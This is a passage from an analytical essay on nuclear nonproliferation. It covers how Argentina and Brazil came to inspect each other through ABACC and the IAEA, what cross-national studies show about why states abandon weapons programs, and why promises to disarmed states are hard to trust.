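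| July 1991 | Guadalajara agreement creates ABACC | Elected | Elected |
| December 1991 | Four-party agreement with the IAEA, in force from March 1994 | Elected | Elected |

Alfonsín took office in December 1983 and wanted close relations with Brazil from the start. The next proposal came from Brazil, where the military still ruled. In May 1984 the diplomat Roberto Abdenur unofficially suggested that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina accepted, but Abdenur's ministry then found that nobody else in the Brazilian government supported the idea, and it had to withdraw the offer.

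Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections in early 1985, as Brazil was returning to civilian rule. Brazil's new president, José Sarney, was politically weak. Congress had picked him as deputy to the popular politician Tancredo Neves, who died before he could take office. Sarney's government called inspections a sensitive matter that needed more discussion at home.

That October a Brazilian military aircraft twice left its route to fly over Pilcaniyeu. A month later the presidents met for the first time, at Foz do Iguaçu on the border, and Alfonsín asked to see the Itaipu dam, a clear sign that the old quarrel was over. The two men declared that their nuclear programs were purely peaceful. Argentina wanted the declaration to mention "bilateral safeguards", but Brazil would agree only to a "joint working group".

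The Cachimbo story broke in 1986, when the group was a month old. Argentina accepted the explanation about nuclear waste and made no public complaint. Adolfo Saracho, in charge of nuclear affairs at its foreign ministry, said in Rio that relations were very good and that "we did not ask for more than that". Roberto Ornstein, from the Argentine nuclear agency, remembered only "some bewilderment". At a 1996 workshop in Israel, policymakers from both countries had given a more worried account, and nobody there disputed that the shafts had seriously alarmed officials and scientists. The Argentines may have been more anxious than they later remembered, but they chose to continue the talks.

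Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. In September he sent a personal envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium too. Ricupero thought the news helped, because Brazil's nuclear establishment had been reluctant to freeze a contest it was losing. "It was as if we had tied the game," he said. Alfonsín visited Aramar in April 1988, and the presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee.

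The presidential visits mattered because they made it harder for either country to keep its plants closed afterward, even though a president can verify almost nothing by walking through an enrichment plant. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, had advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín to a Brazilian plant in return because he feared it would lead to pressure for ever more openness, which it did.

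Mallea and colleagues give considerable weight to trust between the two presidents, but the witnesses and the editors describe that relationship differently. Ricupero spoke of Sarney's sincere friendship for Alfonsín. The book's introduction describes two men who had no common language and were "not particularly friendly", though it also says they developed a strong emotional bond. Both had practical reasons to cooperate. Alfonsín wanted to restore his country's standing after the dictatorship and the war, and Sarney used his foreign successes to assert himself against his own generals. Trusting each other also carried fairly little risk while neither country could enrich much uranium.

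### From declarations to a treaty

Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activities to peaceful purposes. This left a large gap, because Brazil and Argentina had always claimed a right to "peaceful" nuclear explosions. South Africa's program had also begun as a project to develop "peaceful" explosives.

Cooperation sped up after both countries elected new presidents in 1989, though some foreign observers had feared it would collapse. Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, went to Cachimbo in September 1990 and closed the nuclear test shaft there in front of the cameras. On November 28, he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, met at Foz do Iguaçu, renounced nuclear explosions of every kind and approved a common system for accounting for their nuclear material. They also promised to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

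The Guadalajara agreement of July 18, 1991 made this legally binding. It banned all nuclear explosive devices, whatever their declared purpose, because peaceful and military ones could not be technically distinguished. It also created ABACC to run the accounting system. On December 13, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/435. According to the IAEA, it took effect on March 4, 1994. It covers all nuclear material in both countries, so it serves the same purpose as the comprehensive agreement that NPT members must have.

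The two countries thus accepted full inspections before joining the NPT, which requires them. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) attributes the country's change of mind to the easing of tensions after the Cold War and to the stronger process for reviewing the treaty that its members had adopted in 1995.

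Nobody paid Argentina or Brazil to accept mutual inspections, but doing so eased foreign suspicion, and both kept the right to enrich uranium. Some nuclear officials in Rio were still disappointed, because they had hoped for a joint nuclear industry and shrinking budgets had ended most of those plans.

### Was it democracy?

A popular explanation is that the two countries stopped competing because they became democracies. The political scientist Etel Solingen, for example, placed the key breakthroughs after the return to civilian rule. Others, including John Redick, an American specialist on the region, argued that cooperation began before the return to democracy, and Mallea and colleagues agree with them.

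The dates support Redick on cooperation, because democracy cannot have caused steps that military governments took before it arrived. Two military dictators signed the 1980 accord, and a military government sent the letter about Pilcaniyeu. Brazil offered to renounce explosions while a general was still president.

But Solingen has a better case about restraint than about cooperation. The generals exchanged scientists and shared grievances about Washington while each side hid an enrichment plant from the other. Argentina's military government was interested in mutual inspections, but Alfonsín was the first to formally propose them. Neither country's president visited the other's secret plants until both governments were civilian.

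Civilian rule was not enough either, because Brazil's first civilian government, under Sarney, resisted inspections for five years. His successor, Collor, had won a direct election and owed the military less. Collor and Menem had both promised to rescue their economies, which needed foreign investment and technology. Their finance ministries saw the nuclear programs as an expense that also put off investors. This economic motive explains the timing of the 1990 agreement better than democracy does, but it probably would not have produced *mutual* inspections without the ten years of contact that the generals had begun. Two countries are too few to show whether democracies in general are more likely to stop such programs.

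Weakness on both sides helped throughout. Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978 and lost a war to Britain in 1982. Brazil had runaway debts and a weakening military government. Neither could easily afford an arms race, and both were more worried about American sanctions than about each other. Once US officials saw that pressure was not working, they also began encouraging the bilateral talks, and the US government later helped pay for training inspectors.

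### How the neighbors check each other

The system begins with each plant recording how much nuclear material it holds, receives, ships and loses. The national authority in each country collects these records and sends them to ABACC, which has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and an office in Buenos Aires. ABACC then passes reports on to the IAEA. Because both countries use the same rules and forms, an Argentine inspector can read a Brazilian plant's records without learning a new system.

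ABACC then sends inspectors to check the accounting records against the nuclear material on site. The inspectors come from the two countries' own nuclear organizations, and each inspects only in the other country. The IAEA usually inspects alongside them. The two agencies share some equipment and try not to duplicate work, but the IAEA has to reach its own conclusions.

In 2025, ABACC's 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections. The agency covered 75 facilities, so the average was about three inspections per facility every two years, although sensitive plants get far more attention than small laboratories. ABACC also had 45 surveillance cameras and collected 45 samples. It tracked 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material, a count that includes plutonium contained in spent fuel as well as natural and low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

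The work has become routine. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a general safeguards course for Brazilian inspectors, a course on seals and cameras for Argentine inspectors, and frequent meetings with the IAEA. Ten new Argentine inspectors took a course in Buenos Aires in October 2026, and a week later the four parties to the safeguards agreement held the 24th meeting of the committee that oversees it.

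### Two countries that both dislike intrusion

Both countries have an interest in going easy on each other, which is an obvious weakness of the system. Each wants to enrich uranium without outsiders looking too closely, and if one inspects strictly, the other may do the same in return. Mallea and colleagues note that officials in both countries have used the system as a shield against the wider non-proliferation rules, which they consider intrusive.

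A neighbor has the most to lose from a secret bomb program next door, and it has the expertise to spot one. The IAEA's presence matters more, because the agency has no plants of its own to protect. Without the IAEA, ABACC's inspections would be much weaker evidence for the rest of the world.

Neither agency, however, can easily look for nuclear material or activities that a country has not declared. The additional protocol would help with that, but neither country accepted it when the IAEA introduced it in 1997, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor still urges Brazil to accept it. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, removed a commercial reason to sign by agreeing to accept the ABACC system in place of the protocol, for the time being, when members sell enrichment and reprocessing technology.

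At the NPT review conference in May 2026, Brazil (2026) argued that existing arrangements "already provide credible assurances" and that the protocol should not be a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. It also objected to stricter rules for countries without nuclear weapons while those with them fail to disarm. This is a real grievance, but it doesn't answer the technical point. Brazil cited the IAEA's repeated finding that the country had diverted no *declared* material. Without a protocol, the agency cannot extend that finding to undeclared material, as it eventually did for South Africa and Libya.

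### The screens at Resende

Brazil's best-known dispute with inspectors was over a plant it had declared. In the early 2000s it was building a commercial enrichment plant at Resende, in Rio de Janeiro state, using the navy's centrifuges. When IAEA inspectors came to prepare for its opening in 2004, they found the centrifuges hidden behind panels, which Brazil would not remove.

Brazil said it did not want competitors to learn how its centrifuges work. They spin on magnetic bearings, with very little friction. Skeptics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design came from. It had bought parts and blueprints in Europe during the parallel program, which makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Even if the design came from abroad, Brazil could have improved it and had real trade secrets to protect.

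Inspectors don't necessarily need to see a centrifuge. They can measure the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as they did at South Africa's Y Plant, and check that the U-235 balances. But an operator could use an extra pipe behind the panels to feed in undeclared uranium and take out undeclared product, and the declared material would still balance. Inspectors therefore need to see how the machines are connected. They also want some idea of how much the plant could produce.

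The two sides reached a compromise in late 2004. Brazil made the screens smaller and let inspectors see the pipes, valves and connections but not the centrifuges themselves. The plant opened in 2006. The deal met the main technical need but came at an awkward time, because the IAEA was demanding openness from Iran. Critics worried that other countries would ask for screens of their own.

### Fuel for a submarine

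The navy's submarine poses a harder version of the same problem. Inspectors cannot visit a submarine on patrol, and navies do not want anyone to study their reactors. But the fuel is nuclear material, so the IAEA must be able to tell whether any of it is missing.

The NPT does not forbid nuclear propulsion. Article 13 of the four-party agreement allows Brazil to use nuclear material in submarines under "special procedures" that it must first arrange with the IAEA. These would apply while the material is used for propulsion. Nobody has ever put such an arrangement into practice. According to Zona Militar, a defense news site, only six countries operate nuclear-powered submarines, and all six have nuclear weapons. Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and build others with Britain, is also negotiating with the IAEA.

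IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the progress of Brazil's talks with the agency. Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks and submitted a proposal in May 2022. The agency visited the relevant sites later that year and responded with its own outline, designed to protect secrets while still detecting any diversion. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated plans of a prototype reactor it is building on land, and inspectors tested a way of checking the construction without seeing sensitive parts. By November 2024 the two sides still had no arrangement, and the agency expected the technical talks to continue "for the foreseeable future".

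The talks continued in 2026. The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement to the IAEA's board, thanked the agency for a further report and welcomed the cooperation. Brazil told the review conference in May that it had held regular consultations since 2022 and that senior officials from both inspection agencies had toured its facilities, but it announced no agreement.

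The protocol may become the main obstacle. *The Rio Times* reported that diplomats in Vienna had told *Folha* the IAEA was unlikely to approve the procedures unless Brazil gave up some of its old positions, and that Brazil would almost certainly have to accept additional inspections. If they are right, the submarine gives other governments some influence over Brazil that they lacked in the dispute over Resende.

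Brazil argues that its submarine "does not pose proliferation risk" because it will carry only conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium. This fuel does reduce the risk, since it would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. Most existing nuclear submarines use highly enriched uranium, some of which is already suitable for bombs. But uranium counts as low-enriched up to 20%, and reaching that level takes most of the enrichment work needed for weapons grade, which Brazil has the plants to complete.

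Some objections are more about precedent than about Brazil. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prospects for Safeguarding Brazil's Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2017) argues that a class of "nuclear submarine states" would blur the line between countries with and without nuclear weapons. A less trusted government could later demand whatever terms Brazil accepts.

The negotiators have time because the submarine is now 13 years behind schedule, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year, as Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*. The land-based reactor under construction at Aramar, where Sarney received Alfonsín in 1988, will need an arrangement sooner.

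### Brazilians who want to reopen the question

In September 2025 Brazil's minister of mines and energy, Alexandre Silveira, said that Brazil might one day need nuclear weapons to defend itself, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. He presented this as a long-term question and did not propose a change of policy. Within days his ministry called him a "jurist and pacifist" and said that the constitution allowed only peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

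Terra's *O Brasil tem bomba nuclear?* (2026) reports that a constitutional amendment proposed in Congress in 2025 would allow Brazil to leave its non-proliferation agreements and develop nuclear weapons as a deterrent. During the 2026 presidential campaign, Renan Santos, the Missão party's candidate, called for a Brazilian bomb to protect the country's sovereignty. *Renan defende arma nuclear por "soberania" e contra "cobiça" sobre o Brasil* (Penteado and Moreira, 2026) reports that he was willing to ignore both the treaties and the constitution.

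These are isolated voices, as their predecessors were in the 1980s, and official policy has not changed. In May 2026 Brazil told the other NPT members that it had "permanently renounced nuclear weapons". Gallas (2026), in *Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?*, attributes Brazil's lack of a bomb mainly to the cost and the absence of a foreign threat. A government that decided to build one would also have to divert nuclear material without Argentine inspectors noticing, or expel them, which would alert Argentina to what it was doing.

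## What do comparisons across many countries show about why states stop?

Most countries that have considered building a nuclear weapon, including Argentina and Brazil, stopped before they had one. *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies* (Long and Grillot 2000) reports that early in the Cold War, scholars predicted that 25 to 30 states would have nuclear weapons by the 1990s. Only nine have them today. *Never Say Never Again* (Levite 2002/03) mainly credits the United States, for creating a political climate that encouraged other governments to hold back. Other researchers point to alliances, sanctions, trade or changes of leader. Comparing many countries should show which of these mattered, but researchers first have to agree on which countries stopped.

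### Counting the states that stopped

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, sorts countries by whether they only explored the idea of a weapons program, launched one, or acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten in the last group appear to be today's nine nuclear powers plus South Africa, which leaves out Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Long and Grillot include those three because they count inherited arsenals.

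| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bleek | States that at least explored a weapons program | 31 |
| Bleek | States that launched one | 17 |
| Bleek | States that acquired deliverable weapons | 10 |
| Long and Grillot | Known nuclear states that gave up their arsenals | 4 of 11 |
| Bourdais Park and Chung | States that gave up finished weapons, including inherited ones | 4 |

The Belfer Center, which published Bleek's paper, says that 17 states launched programs, but an announcement about the paper from Bleek's own institute gives the total as 16.

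Whether stopping appears more common than succeeding depends on what counts as starting a weapons program. *Deproliferation Dynamics*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, says that three times as many states have started and stopped weapons programs as have succeeded. If ten succeeded, that would mean thirty stopped and forty started, which is more than Bleek's total for states that even explored a program. On Bleek's figures, 21 states explored a program without getting the bomb, about two for every success. Only seven launched a program without getting the bomb, fewer than one for every success.

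Other researchers use broader definitions. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, ask why states give up "nuclear weapon activities". Mehta (2020), in *Delaying Doomsday*, also studies every state that engaged in such activity, which can include research that never became a program. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, counts even a small reversal as rollback.

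It can also be hard to say when a state stopped. Levite describes "nuclear hedging", a strategy between pursuing the bomb and giving it up, in which a government keeps the option of building one. Mattiacci and Jones address this difficulty by modeling proliferation as a process in which states can move backward as well as forward.

### Threats and allies

Petrovics cites earlier studies which found that states under military threat were more likely to start a nuclear weapons program and more likely to carry it through to a test. It would make sense for such states to stop when the threat passes, as South Africa did.

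The statistics support only part of this. Petrovics followed states seeking nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2012 and recorded each year whether they expanded or cut back their enrichment and reprocessing plants. The odds that such a state would expand its plants in a given year were more than twice as high during the Cold War as after 1990, but the odds that it would cut them back did not clearly change. Ukraine fits the theory worst, since it gave up its warheads while its relations with Russia were worsening.

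An ally's protection can also make a state feel safe. Bleek and Lorber (2014) found that nuclear security guarantees reduce the recipients' incentive to build their own weapons, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a collection of studies. This effect is hard to measure because a guarantee reassures a government only as far as the government believes it. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) had to judge case by case how much protection each state's allies gave it, how serious a threat it faced, and how strong it was compared with its enemies.

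South Korea shows why that judgment is hard. It was allied with the United States and hosted American nuclear weapons, yet it began secret work on its own in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It gave up the program under American pressure, but Jimmy Carter's later plan to withdraw the remaining ground troops revived its worry about American protection.

Taiwan began its program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States, which Taiwan relied on for protection and reactor fuel, made it stop in the 1970s, and again in 1988 after a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear institute had informed the CIA.

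In both places the alliance made a bomb less necessary, but it also gave the United States something to threaten to take away. Kerr attributes both decisions to American pressure, so they shouldn't be counted simply as evidence that allies feel safe.

Sweden stopped pursuing nuclear weapons without belonging to any alliance. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019), Swedish leaders planned early in the Cold War to acquire them, but by the 1960s the country was a leader of the international disarmament movement. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

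### Sanctions and rewards

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the poor record of sanctions against existing programs leaves out most of what they achieve. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions believable. Miller found that sanctions have since deterred other states from starting programs, though they have failed to halt ongoing ones.

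A government that depends on the United States and expects sanctions will probably never start a weapons program. Those that start anyway mostly think they can withstand sanctions, so sanctions tend to fail once imposed. Looking only at countries under sanctions therefore shows mostly failures and misses any governments that the threat deterred. *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller's later book, reports statistical evidence that the threat deterred countries dependent on the United States. Taiwan was also dependent, but it had started its program before Congress acted, which may be why pressure could still work.

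Petrovics compared sanctions with other policies that foreign governments use. The table shows how often a weapons-seeking state changed its plants in the year after facing each policy, and how often it did so in other years.

| Policy | Cut back: with policy / without | Expanded: with policy / without |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 12% / 5% | 15% / 14% |
| Limited defense agreement | 14% / 6% | 14% / 15% |
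| Foreign aid | 6% / 9% | 13% / 16% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 6% / 9% | 16% / 14% |
| Explicit military threat | 8% / 8% | 23% / 14% |
| Military dispute | 9% / 6% | 16% / 10% |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often backfires, because governments also judge another country's intentions by its policies. A long-term agreement suggests that the other side is friendly, so a bomb is less necessary, while a threat suggests the opposite. On this view, foreign aid works less well than other rewards because it provides money without any commitment about the future.

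The evidence is weaker than that conclusion. The 23% figure for military threats represents only six of 26 observations. Petrovics also ran a regression, which tries to separate the effect of each policy from the effects of the other policies, the period and the state's own past behavior. Among the rewards, only nuclear cooperation agreements still had a clear link with rollback, multiplying the odds by about 1.8. Sanctions had no clear effect in either direction. Being the target in a military dispute multiplied the odds of rollback by about 2.8, more than any reward did, but it also multiplied the odds of expansion by about 1.9, so force seems to have been risky rather than ineffective.

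Rewarding a weapons-seeking state with nuclear technology could also help it build a weapon. Gartzke and Kroenig cite a study by Brown and Kaplow (2014), which found that the IAEA's technical aid makes proliferation more likely. Both results may be right, since the same reactor deal can reassure a government and train its engineers.

Mehta puts more faith in threats, arguing in *Delaying Doomsday* that a state is most likely to give up its program when other countries offer rewards and threaten sanctions, with military force in the background. Mehta tested this on data covering many countries and years, then looked more closely at cases including India, Iran, North Korea and Libya. In a review for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Vivek Thangam calls the evidence overwhelming but raises two problems. The first is that Mehta records only whether a state was under sanctions, so a travel ban on a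 few officials counts the same as cutting off an entire industry. The second is that fear of attack is one reason states want the bomb.

Mehta and Petrovics disagree partly because Mehta measures whether a state ended its program, while Petrovics measures whether its plants shrank from one year to the next. Iran's 2003 freeze therefore counts as rollback for Petrovics, even though Iran reversed it in 2005. Libya fits Mehta's account well, because Gaddafi faced sanctions, feared an invasion and had a deal on offer. South Africa fits neither account, because no foreign government could reward it for giving up bombs it had never admitted to having.

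### New leaders and open economies

Mehta also finds that a change of leader helps end nuclear programs. In Iran, for example, Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013 and agreed to limits on the nuclear program two years later, though the United States left that agreement in 2018. A new leader can drop a program without admitting to a mistake. De Klerk, Collor and Menem all acted within about a year and a half of taking office. But a new leader isn't necessary, since Gaddafi had ruled Libya for 34 years when he gave up his program.

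Whether the new government is democratic matters less. Long and Grillot point out that most nuclear powers were democracies at the time they were writing, and that many dictatorships have never had nuclear weapons.

Etel Solingen has the best-known economic explanation. In 1994 she argued that nuclear policy depends on which of two domestic coalitions is winning. One, which includes exporters and people with money to invest, wants to open the economy. It needs foreign loans, markets and technology, which a weapons program puts at risk. The other consists of groups that openness would hurt, such as state employees, firms that compete with imports, and often the armed forces. Her 2007 book extended the argument by comparing East Asia, where most governments relied on exports and gave up the bomb, with the Middle East, where more governments had turned inward.

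Her theory fits Collor and Menem well, because both had promised economic rescue and needed foreign money. It also fits Taiwan and South Korea, but both depended on the United States for security as well as trade, so their cases cannot show which dependence mattered more.

Long and Grillot say the theory has very little relevance to South Africa or Ukraine. In South Africa, business took no position on nuclear weapons, the opposition did not challenge the government over them, and the public treated them as a state secret. In Ukraine, decision-makers paid little attention to economic interest groups or opinion polls. This is a good objection to the idea that coalitions lobbied for disarmament, but a leader can respond to economic trouble without being lobbied about nuclear weapons. Long and Grillot themselves report that more than 100 companies left South Africa between 1985 and 1988, and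 that economic isolation helped make the old policy unsustainable.

### Beliefs about belonging to the West

Long and Grillot's own explanation is that all states want to be safe, but how leaders see their country and its place in the world shapes how they try to achieve this. White South African leaders believed that their country was part of the West. They had fought alongside Britain in the Second World War, tried to join NATO and, in 1955, signed a naval agreement with Britain that they hoped would lead to something more. As Horton also argued, they wanted ties with the West throughout and changed only their view of whether a bomb would help.

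Unlike a simple explanation based on threats, this accounts for how the same aim could lead a government first to build bombs and then to destroy them. But the belief stayed the same, so it can't explain the timing. Long and Grillot accept this and attribute the change of strategy to the end of the Cold War and the country's growing isolation.

Long and Grillot's evidence for Ukraine is less convincing. They quote many statements by Ukrainian leaders that the country was European, including Kravchuk's statement that its membership in the community of European nations depended on giving up the weapons. But Ukraine wanted recognition and money from Western governments, so its leaders had good reason to say such things whether or not they believed them. Long and Grillot also cite the foreign policy doctrine of July 1993 as a sign of Ukraine's Western outlook, but in the same document Ukraine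 claimed ownership of the warheads. And Britain and France have never seen a conflict between having nuclear weapons and being Western. The belief that mattered was the narrower one that the West would not accept *Ukraine* with nuclear weapons, and American officials had told Ukraine as much.

Long and Grillot warn against drawing general rules from two cases, but they suggest that governments negotiating with a potential nuclear state should consider its sense of identity as well as its security. They also doubt that it is wise to start by calling the state a "rogue nation".

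### Why the statistics settle so little

There are very few cases to compare. Scheinman (2021) notes that because only a handful of states have developed nuclear weapons, researchers understand much more about why states have not. One of Petrovics's calculations uses 1,029 observations, but each is one country in one year, and Pakistan in 1985 is hardly independent of Pakistan in 1986. The data contain about 77 instances of rollback, far more than the number of countries that ever gave up a program, because a state can cut back several times and still continue its program.

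Most of the states that stopped were also far from having a weapon. A government that closes a laboratory after a few years of research gives up much less than South Africa did, but the two cases may count equally in a list of "reversals".

South Africa's decision was hard to explain because several causes arrived together, and this problem is worse in comparisons across countries. Six of the seven states in the earlier sections made their decisions between 1989 and 1994, when the Cold War ended, governments changed and economies opened. A statistical model may treat these decisions as six separate events when they were largely the result of one. Bourdais Park and Chung argue that in the four states that gave up finished weapons, change in world politics and pressure to create or replace a regime reinforced each other. If so, there may be no answer to which of the two led these states to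 give up their weapons.

The hardest problem is selection. The states that gave up their weapons or programs may be the ones that wanted the bomb least, and other governments may have offered deals mainly to those states because they were willing to talk. An invented example shows how this can distort a comparison. Suppose forty states have weapons programs. Half want the bomb badly and half do not, and foreign governments offer a deal to twenty of the forty.

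| | Offered a deal | Of these, stopped | Not offered a deal | Of these, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak desire for the bomb | 15 | 12 (80%) | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Strong desire for the bomb | 5 | 1 (20%) | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| All states | 20 | 13 (65%) | 20 | 7 (35%) |

The deal made no difference in any of the rows above the bottom one. In the bottom row, 65% of the states that were offered a deal stopped, compared with 35% of the others, but that gap comes entirely from which states got the offers. Researchers can avoid mistaking such a gap for an effect of the deal if they know how badly each state wanted the bomb, but governments hide that, sometimes from their own officials. Petrovics tries to address part of the problem by looking at what states did in the year after they faced a policy. That doesn't help if a government had already begun to lose interest before it signed the agreement.

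Miller argues that selection has the opposite effect with sanctions, making a useful policy look useless. Much of the success of nonproliferation policy may be in countries that never appear in a dataset of weapons programs. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, notes that most nations have legally renounced nuclear weapons, although doing so has disadvantages for all of them because nobody can predict how dangerous the world will become.

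Methods that worked in the past might not work in the future, even if these studies estimate their past effects correctly. Much of the evidence is about American pressure and promises. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that US nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective because of a less favorable balance of power, political polarization at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad.

### Do programs become harder to end as they advance?

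Comparisons across countries support the finding that few states give up nuclear weapons once they have built them. Of the 31 states in Bleek's count that explored a weapons program, 14 (45%) never launched one. Of the 17 that did, seven (41%) never acquired weapons. Of the ten that acquired weapons, only one (10%), South Africa, has given them up.

These percentages are rough because some states that never acquired weapons, such as Iraq, did not choose to stop. Still, the rate hardly changes between the first two stages and then falls sharply, so having a finished weapon seems to matter more than how many years or how much money a state spent developing it.

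Adding Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would make the fall much smaller, because four states out of 13 is 31%. But these three states had not built their weapons and could not launch them at independence, so they are poor evidence of how states treat weapons of their own.

South Africa is the obvious test of the claim that states rarely give up nuclear weapons they have built, because it built six bombs and gave them up. One exception doesn't disprove the claim, but it shows how little evidence the claim rests on. If de Klerk had kept the bombs, the rate of giving them up would be zero, and we could easily conclude that no state ever does.

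South Africa's case also bears on why states rarely give up finished arsenals. Armed forces, laboratories and voters may become attached to the weapons, or perhaps only the states that want the bomb most ever finish one, which would make the rarity another selection effect. South Africa finished its bombs even though the threat was remote and nobody had worked out how to use them. It then gave them up, which fits the second explanation.

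South Africa also fits the first explanation, because its program was small and secret, so very few people could become attached to it. De Klerk could destroy its weapons without having to persuade voters that the country would be safe without them. Of the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, only Israel does not confirm having them, and hardly anyone there or abroad doubts that it does.

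## Why is a promise to a disarmed state hard to trust?

South Africa destroyed its bombs without a deal, but governments that bargain over their weapons usually want something in return, such as money, recognition, an end to sanctions or a promise that nobody will attack them. They can count money when it arrives, but a promise of safety has to hold for decades after the weapons are gone, when the state has less power to punish anyone who breaks it.

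The difficulty is a commitment problem, which arises when one side of a bargain will later have both a reason and the power to break it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account. War harms everyone involved, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail because each hides or exaggerates its strength and resolve, or because no one can enforce the settlement.

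Fearon traces the distrust to the situation, which gives one side a reason to break its promise even if neither side is greedy or misreads the other. A government may sincerely mean to keep a promise when it signs, yet find ten years later that breaking it would have few consequences for itself.

The problem is worse when the thing being traded is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Fearon made this argument about territory, but it applies at least as well to nuclear weapons.

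People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because a cheat expects retaliation. This fails when cheating leaves the victim unable to retaliate. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to kill the other by shooting him in the back. Gaddafi, who was killed in 2011, likewise had no chance to retaliate later.

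A state that is building weapons also can't credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more later, so its rivals have a reason to attack before it finishes. Fearon points out that such a state may gain by limiting its own strength. A government deciding whether to disarm therefore has to compare the danger of being attacked because it is weak with the danger of being attacked because it is arming.

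### How sure does a government need to be?

Suppose a government puts these values on its choices, in arbitrary units:

- **K** is what keeping the weapons is worth.
- **b** is what it gets at once for giving them up.
- **a** is what it gets later if the other side keeps its promise.
- **L** is what it loses if the other side breaks its promise.

If *p* is the chance that the other side keeps its promise, giving up the weapons is worth b + pa − (1 − p)L on average. The government should agree only if this is at least K, which means:

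**p ≥ (K − b + L) / (a + L)**

| | K | b | a | L | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 73% |
| Three extra units paid at once | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 53% |
| Three units moved from later to now | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 67% |
| A broken promise does less harm | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 43% |
| Keeping the weapons does more harm than good | −2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 47% |

Payment in advance helps because the state keeps it whatever happens later. But in the second row, the government gets twice what its weapons are worth, paid on the first day, and still needs better than even odds that the promise will be kept, because a broken promise would harm it so much. Paying the same total sooner, as in the third row, helps less than paying more.

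Negotiators also like to break a deal into small steps. This helps because the harm from a broken promise shrinks by more than the size of the step. If every number shrank to a tenth, the chance needed would stay the same, and ten equal steps would be no safer than one big one. But a state that has given up a tenth of its arsenal can still defend itself, so L might be 0.1 rather than 1. With K at 0.2, b at 0.1 and a at 0.5, the chance needed falls to 33%. The other side also has more reason to keep its promise, since it would lose the remaining steps if it cheated.

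This pushes much of the danger to the end. In a footnote, Fearon adds that war over valuable land is possible only if even the smallest feasible transfer sharply changes the military odds. Otherwise the two sides could keep trading small pieces. Giving up the last few bombs may change the odds that sharply. Protection is also hard to deliver in installments. Ukraine received its reactor fuel as its warheads left, but the promise to respect its borders had to hold after they were all gone.

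The seven states depended on such promises to different degrees. South Africa needed none. Argentina and Brazil each kept enrichment plants and could shut out the other's inspectors if the other did so first. Ukraine relied on Russia's restraint, and Russia broke its promise twenty years later. Libya relied on the restraint of the United States and Britain, but its program was worth so little and sanctions hurt it so much that Gaddafi's situation may have been close to the one in the last row of the table.

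### Deals that enforce themselves

A deal may last without trust if breaking it would lead the disarmed state to restart its weapons program. Spaniel (2019) modeled a state that could build nuclear weapons at some cost and a rival that could offer it concessions not to. When building is neither too expensive nor certain to provoke an attack, the rival offers concessions that match the value of the program, and the state accepts at once. The rival keeps making concessions because the state would resume the program if they stopped.

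In *Give peace a (second) chance*, Bas and Coe (2018) model when such deals are possible. In their model, a deal can be made only if the alternative is a costly conflict. It is most likely either early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes the program is close to success. The threat of sanctions enforces an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. The late deal also has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early offer and continue its program.

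A state that waits for a late offer may never get one. In an earlier model by Bas and Coe, there is no deal, and the rival watches the program and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. Because the rival sees only part of the program, it may act too late or start a war over a bomb that was far from ready.

These models deal mostly with states that have a program rather than an arsenal. They imply that a state can hold the other side to a deal only if it could plausibly start again. The more thoroughly it dismantles its program, the more it has to rely on the other side's goodwill, but if it keeps too much, it will have trouble convincing anyone that it has stopped.

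### Threats make promises harder to believe

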